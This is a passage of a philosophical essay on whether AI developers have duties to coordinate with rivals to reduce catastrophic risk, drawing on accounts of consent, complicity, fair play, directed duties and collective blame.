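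Consent is much harder to get when a risk falls on everyone. Doctors need each patient's informed consent, but Häggström points out that giving every person on Earth a veto would block any project that affects many people. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This is a reasonable substitute, but it changes the objection, because a developer with a democratic mandate might still be exposing billions of people who hadn't consented, either because they voted no or because they had no vote.

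A right against risk also threatens to forbid almost everything, including driving. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines the replies that a risk violates the right only above some threshold, and that people may impose risks if they compensate those exposed. It argues that both replies face serious practical problems, and that the threat of paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can explain where the threshold lies. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, thinks philosophers should look for the solution in the nature of risk rather than the nature of rights. Compensation is no use if AI causes extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. The exact threshold matters less if the risk is as high as Häggström believes, since any plausible threshold would be far below 10 per cent. But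 developers who put the risk at one in a million could fairly ask why that is above the threshold.

Even where the right is clear, it requires less than a duty to coordinate. Suppose a developer's own models are safe, but it refuses to join an inspection scheme that its more dangerous rivals would join only if it did. The developer may have broken no promise, and it exposes nobody to a grave risk, so someone who objects only to imposing risks can't fault it. But someone who grounds duties in outcomes can say that it should have joined if doing so would probably have slowed its rivals.

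### Complicity

Christopher Kutz's account of complicity does better with cases in which one party makes no difference. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, about 1,000 Allied planes with 8,000 crewmen firebombed Dresden in 1945, and just as many people would have died if one plane had stayed at home. Each crewman could truthfully say that he had made no difference. *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz 2000) nevertheless holds each of them accountable, because each intentionally took part in the bombing. Kutz's principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, makes me accountable for the harm we do together "independently of the actual difference I make".

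This explains why an employee of a reckless developer can't escape all responsibility by saying that the company would have hired someone else. Kutz discusses Miriam, a pacifist who does research with military uses in a laboratory funded by the US Defense Department. She says that she only works in the lab, but her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. An engineer who speeds up the training of a dangerous model is in a similar position. Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on whether people are psychologically able to keep believing such an account of their work, since some people deceive themselves very well. Pauer-Studer would ask whether the account is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation they serve.

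Complicity is much harder to apply to rival companies, because each bomber meant to take part in a joint attack, whereas each developer is trying to beat the others. In *Problematic Accountability*, another chapter of the same book, Kutz calls harms such as pollution "unstructured" and accepts that the usual basis for complicity is missing when polluters don't intend to do anything together. If two drivers agreed to race through a town and one of them killed a pedestrian, we would blame both, even though each wanted to win. But developers have made no such agreement, and most say they would prefer a slower pace.

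Torpman (2024) argues in *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases* that people have reason not to contribute causally to avoidable harm, even when the harm would happen without them. This reason doesn't require a joint intention. An act contributes if it belongs to a set of acts that is just large enough to produce the harm. In Torpman's example, you are one of five bystanders who must all steady a scaffold to keep a worker from falling, and you know that the other four won't. You still have a reason to step in, because otherwise you are among the causes of the fall, but the time and danger involved can outweigh that reason. A developer whose restraint would change nothing might have a reason of this kind to stop, though a weak one if even a modest sacrifice could outweigh it.

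Neither account gives a developer much reason to seek an agreement with its rivals. The developer could avoid complicity by closing its dangerous project without negotiating with them, even if an agreement would have saved many more people.

### Fair play

Suppose that four of five developers hold back, which is enough to avert the danger, while the fifth carries on and takes their customers. The fifth hasn't made the disaster any more likely, but it gets both safety and profit from the others' restraint. Torpman notes that some philosophers, including Garrett Cullity, ground each person's reason to contribute in fairness. On this view, if a group has a duty to act, each member should do part of the work. Fairness thus explains a complaint that we may miss if we look only at outcomes. Even if we count the unfairness as part of a bad outcome, the four who held back may feel that the fifth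 owes something to them in particular.

The fifth developer might answer that it never asked the others to hold back, and that it owes nothing for a favour it didn't request. That would be a good answer if it had merely benefited from the added safety, but it is much weaker if the developer has used the others' restraint to take their customers.

Fair play has little force before anyone has begun to cooperate. If all five developers are racing, none is taking advantage of another's restraint, so fairness alone doesn't require anyone to make the first offer. A group can also treat its own members fairly while harming everyone else, as a price-fixing cartel can. We therefore need to know whether a scheme does any good before deciding that people should do their share of it.

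### A duty owed to nobody?

The developer that refused to join the inspection scheme may not have wronged anyone in particular, in which case it is unclear who could complain. Darwall's *Why Obligations Can’t Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* distinguishes obligations that we owe to someone from "obligations period". If I promise to help you move house, I owe it to you, and only you can release me from the promise, or forgive me or seek compensation if I don't turn up. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* (Jonker 2020) takes up T. M. Scanlon's example of cutting down a redwood just for fun, which is wrong but needn't wrong anybody, since the duty not to do it may rest on the value of the tree.

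An outcome-grounded duty to coordinate looks more like the duty to spare the redwood, but people may still be entitled to demand that developers fulfil it. Jonker rejects the idea that only the person to whom we owe a duty may demand that we perform it. For example, bystanders can rightly insist that a bully leave a timid victim alone. On Darwall's account, any member of the moral community may hold us accountable for what we are morally obligated to do, whether or not we owe it to anyone in particular. Darwall compares this to criminal law, in which the public prosecutes, whereas in private law victims bring their own claims for compensation. A citizen with no personal connection to a developer could therefore demand that the company answer its rivals' offer, and blame it for refusing without an excuse.

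On Darwall's view, something is a duty only if others could rightly blame us for leaving it undone without an excuse. Anyone who grounds a duty to coordinate in outcomes must therefore show that the good it would do is important enough, and the sacrifice reasonable enough, for the public to demand it. It is clearer that a developer could be blamed for refusing to publish its terms than for refusing to risk bankruptcy.

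An outcome-grounded duty does miss something if it is owed to nobody. On Jonker's account, the person we wrong is owed an apology and redress, and can forgive us. Suppose an AI model helps someone carry out an attack that kills 500 people, and an agreement its developer rejected would have prevented it. A purely outcome-grounded theory can recommend that the company compensate the families because this will deter others or relieve suffering. But the families may want the company to recognise that it failed *them*. Someone who believes in outcome-grounded duties can agree that it did if they also accept duties not to expose people to grave risks, but the value of coordination alone doesn't explain the families' special claim.

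### Blame when every firm has an excuse

It can be even harder to find someone to blame when several parties fail together. In Campbell and Torpman's volume, Blomberg and Petersson describe parents who can pay a voluntary school tax or keep the money for private teaching. Far too few are paying to sustain the local school, so any parent who pays will only leave their own children worse off. No parent seems to breach a duty by keeping the money, yet together they give their children a considerably poorer education than they could have.

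If we blame the parents as a group, individual parents will feel blamed. John Stuart Mill thought that blame aims to produce guilt, which is unpleasant enough to count as a kind of punishment. It seems unfair to punish people who did nothing wrong, and incoherent to expect them to feel guilty. Blomberg and Petersson answer that people can feel guilty from the group's point of view while knowing that they are innocent as individuals. In one of their cases, Patrick is travelling with fellow football supporters who start wrecking a train carriage. He tells them to stop and tries to restrain one of them, but they wreck it anyway. Patrick has done all that anyone could reasonably expect, but if he identifies with the group, he may fittingly feel guilty about what "we" did.

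This guilt might lead Patrick to apologise for the group and press the others to apologise too, whereas a bystander would only feel indignant. Similarly, if a developer published fair terms, got no reply and a disaster followed, its leaders shouldn't dismiss it. They could help repair the damage, release what they knew about the danger and keep pressing the rest of the industry to change.

Blomberg and Petersson hold that blaming a group makes sense only if its members could have identified with it when it failed. A shared space and easy communication help people identify with a group, but the world's polluters may be too numerous and scattered to do so. Five developers whose leaders know one another are more likely to meet this condition, although competition makes it harder for them to think as "we". A company may have no feelings, so the people who run it would have to feel any guilt.

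Before blaming the developers as a group, we should examine each one's excuse. A developer that would have gone ahead whatever the others did can't use their unwillingness to stop as an excuse, as Goodin argued about the bystanders and the beam. If a developer wrongly believed its rivals were unwilling, it may be at fault for not asking them. If every developer was ready to stop, made a serious effort to find out whether the others were too, and was misled through bad luck, perhaps none of them deserves individual blame. We could still say that they failed together and must find a better way to communicate.

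Radenovic (2024), in *On Collective Responsibility*, thinks collective responsibility is so open to abuse that its dangers outweigh any benefit. A careless developer could escape attention by blaming "the industry", or a government could fine a careful company for what its rivals did. We can avoid both abuses by refusing to infer an individual's guilt from the group's. Blomberg and Petersson's distinction between the two kinds of guilt helps, though it may be too subtle for courts or newspapers to maintain.

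### Shareholders, staff and fellow citizens

A developer's duty to coordinate may conflict with its duties to shareholders, or with any promise of secure jobs it has made to its staff. Darwall points out that we can't settle such conflicts just by listing what we owe to whom. If I have made incompatible promises to two people, I have to ask which promise is weightier, and the answer isn't itself something I owe to either of them.

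Shareholders have accepted the risk of losing their investment, but the public hasn't agreed to risk death to protect it. Shareholders therefore have a weak claim against an agreement with a real chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a stronger one against an agreement that would probably achieve nothing. Staff have a better claim if they gave up other work because of a definite promise. Even if a duty to coordinate outweighs that promise, the company still owes them something, and should apologise and make up for their losses as far as it can.

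Governments have special duties to protect their own citizens. Suppose that if a state with 4 per cent of the world's population held back alone, the chance of human extinction would fall by 1 percentage point, but the chance that a rival would wipe out the state's citizens would rise by 3 points. If everyone counts equally, holding back is clearly better. If the state gives each citizen *w* times the weight of a foreigner, it gains 1 × (96 + 4*w*) by holding back and loses 3 × 4*w*. The loss is greater than the gain when *w* is above 12. Someone who thinks a government may favour its citizens that heavily should accept that it may refuse to hold back alone.

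The conflict mostly disappears if both states would hold back, because a global catastrophe would kill citizens, staff and shareholders along with everyone else. Like Parfit's two parents, states that each put their own people first can leave both peoples worse protected. Special ties are therefore a better reason to refuse to hold back alone than to refuse an agreement that preserves each side's security.

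### Lying to rivals, or forcing them to stop

If a slowdown could save millions of lives, an outcome-grounded duty might seem to permit a developer to trick its rivals into one. The developer could fake an alarming test result, or promise to pause and secretly carry on. Someone might even propose sabotaging a competitor's data centre.

These methods would often undermine the coordination they were meant to produce. Coordination depends on each developer believing what the others say about their models and plans, and a developer that faked one warning would find it harder to persuade anybody of a real one. But this reply depends on the lie being discovered, or at least on a serious chance of it, so it doesn't explain what would be wrong with a lie that was certain to work.

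A better reply is that an outcome-grounded duty need not be the only duty. A developer can have a duty to bring about a slowdown by honest means without being permitted to use fraud, as in Andrić's example of saving people from starvation by fraud. Consequentialists can't give this reply. It also concedes something to the agent-relative view, since the limit on fraud doesn't come from the value of coordination.

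Some pressure on rivals is acceptable. A developer may refuse to share research with a company that won't accept inspection, or may support a law that requires inspection. Unlike sabotage, these methods leave the decision with the companies or with an accountable government.

The agent-relative view isn't always gentler. If the taxi driver accelerates towards the gap after the passengers have refused, one of them is allowed to grab the keys, because people may defend themselves against someone who is wrongly endangering them. Anyone who thinks developers are doing the same to all of us has to explain why private force against them would be wrong. They can reply that legislators and courts could still act, and that an attack might kill people and wouldn't stop the other companies. Häggström recommends political pressure, strict regulation in the United States and then binding international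 agreements, which is roughly what someone concerned with outcomes would choose.

### Three rivals, different verdicts

The two groundings lead to different conclusions mainly when a developer's restraint would do no good. In the table, the unwilling rival will race whatever happens, and if the developer stops alone, the total risk rises from 8 to 10 per cent, as in the earlier example of a careful developer. In the last column, another company will release an equally dangerous model the next day.

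| | Willing rival | Unwilling rival | Restraint changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes** | Make an agreement and hold back together | May go ahead, but keep offering terms | No duty to stop, but signal if it might help |
| **Risk without consent** | Stop imposing grave risk, with or without an agreement | Stop, unless those exposed would accept the lower risk | Stop |
| **Complicity** | Leave any joint wrong | Applies only if the two are acting together | Applies only if the two are acting together |
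| **Fair play** | Do a fair share once the rival does | No duty yet | Join in if others are already holding back |

Both views imply that a developer should end up holding back if its rival is willing to cooperate. The views differ about the months before an agreement. Someone who objects to imposing risk would tell both companies to stop at once, while someone who looks to outcomes might let them continue during negotiations if that made a lasting agreement more likely.

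The unwilling rival is the hardest case for the agent-relative view, because everyone is 2 percentage points safer if the careful developer goes ahead. Passengers who can't leave a taxi, and who know that a more reckless driver will take over if their careful one stops, would probably ask the careful driver to carry on. If consent is what matters, insisting on stopping for their sake seems odd. But unlike a driver whose passengers have asked him to continue, developers only guess whether the public would agree, and they profit from guessing that it would. A company that relies on this argument should let independent evaluators check its figures and a public authority decide whether to accept the risk. Someone who grounds duties in outcomes should want the same, because a company that misjudges how careful it is makes things worse.

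The disagreement is plain when restraint changes nothing. Suppose a criminal gang orders me to shoot a stranger, and another member will certainly do it if I refuse. Most people think I still must not shoot. If releasing a dangerous model is enough like shooting, a developer must not release it, even though its refusal will save nobody. The comparison is imperfect, because the developer doesn't intend anyone to die and the model may do a lot of good. But even if the replaceability claim shows that a developer has no outcome-grounded duty to stop alone, the developer may still have a duty not to be the one that puts people in danger.
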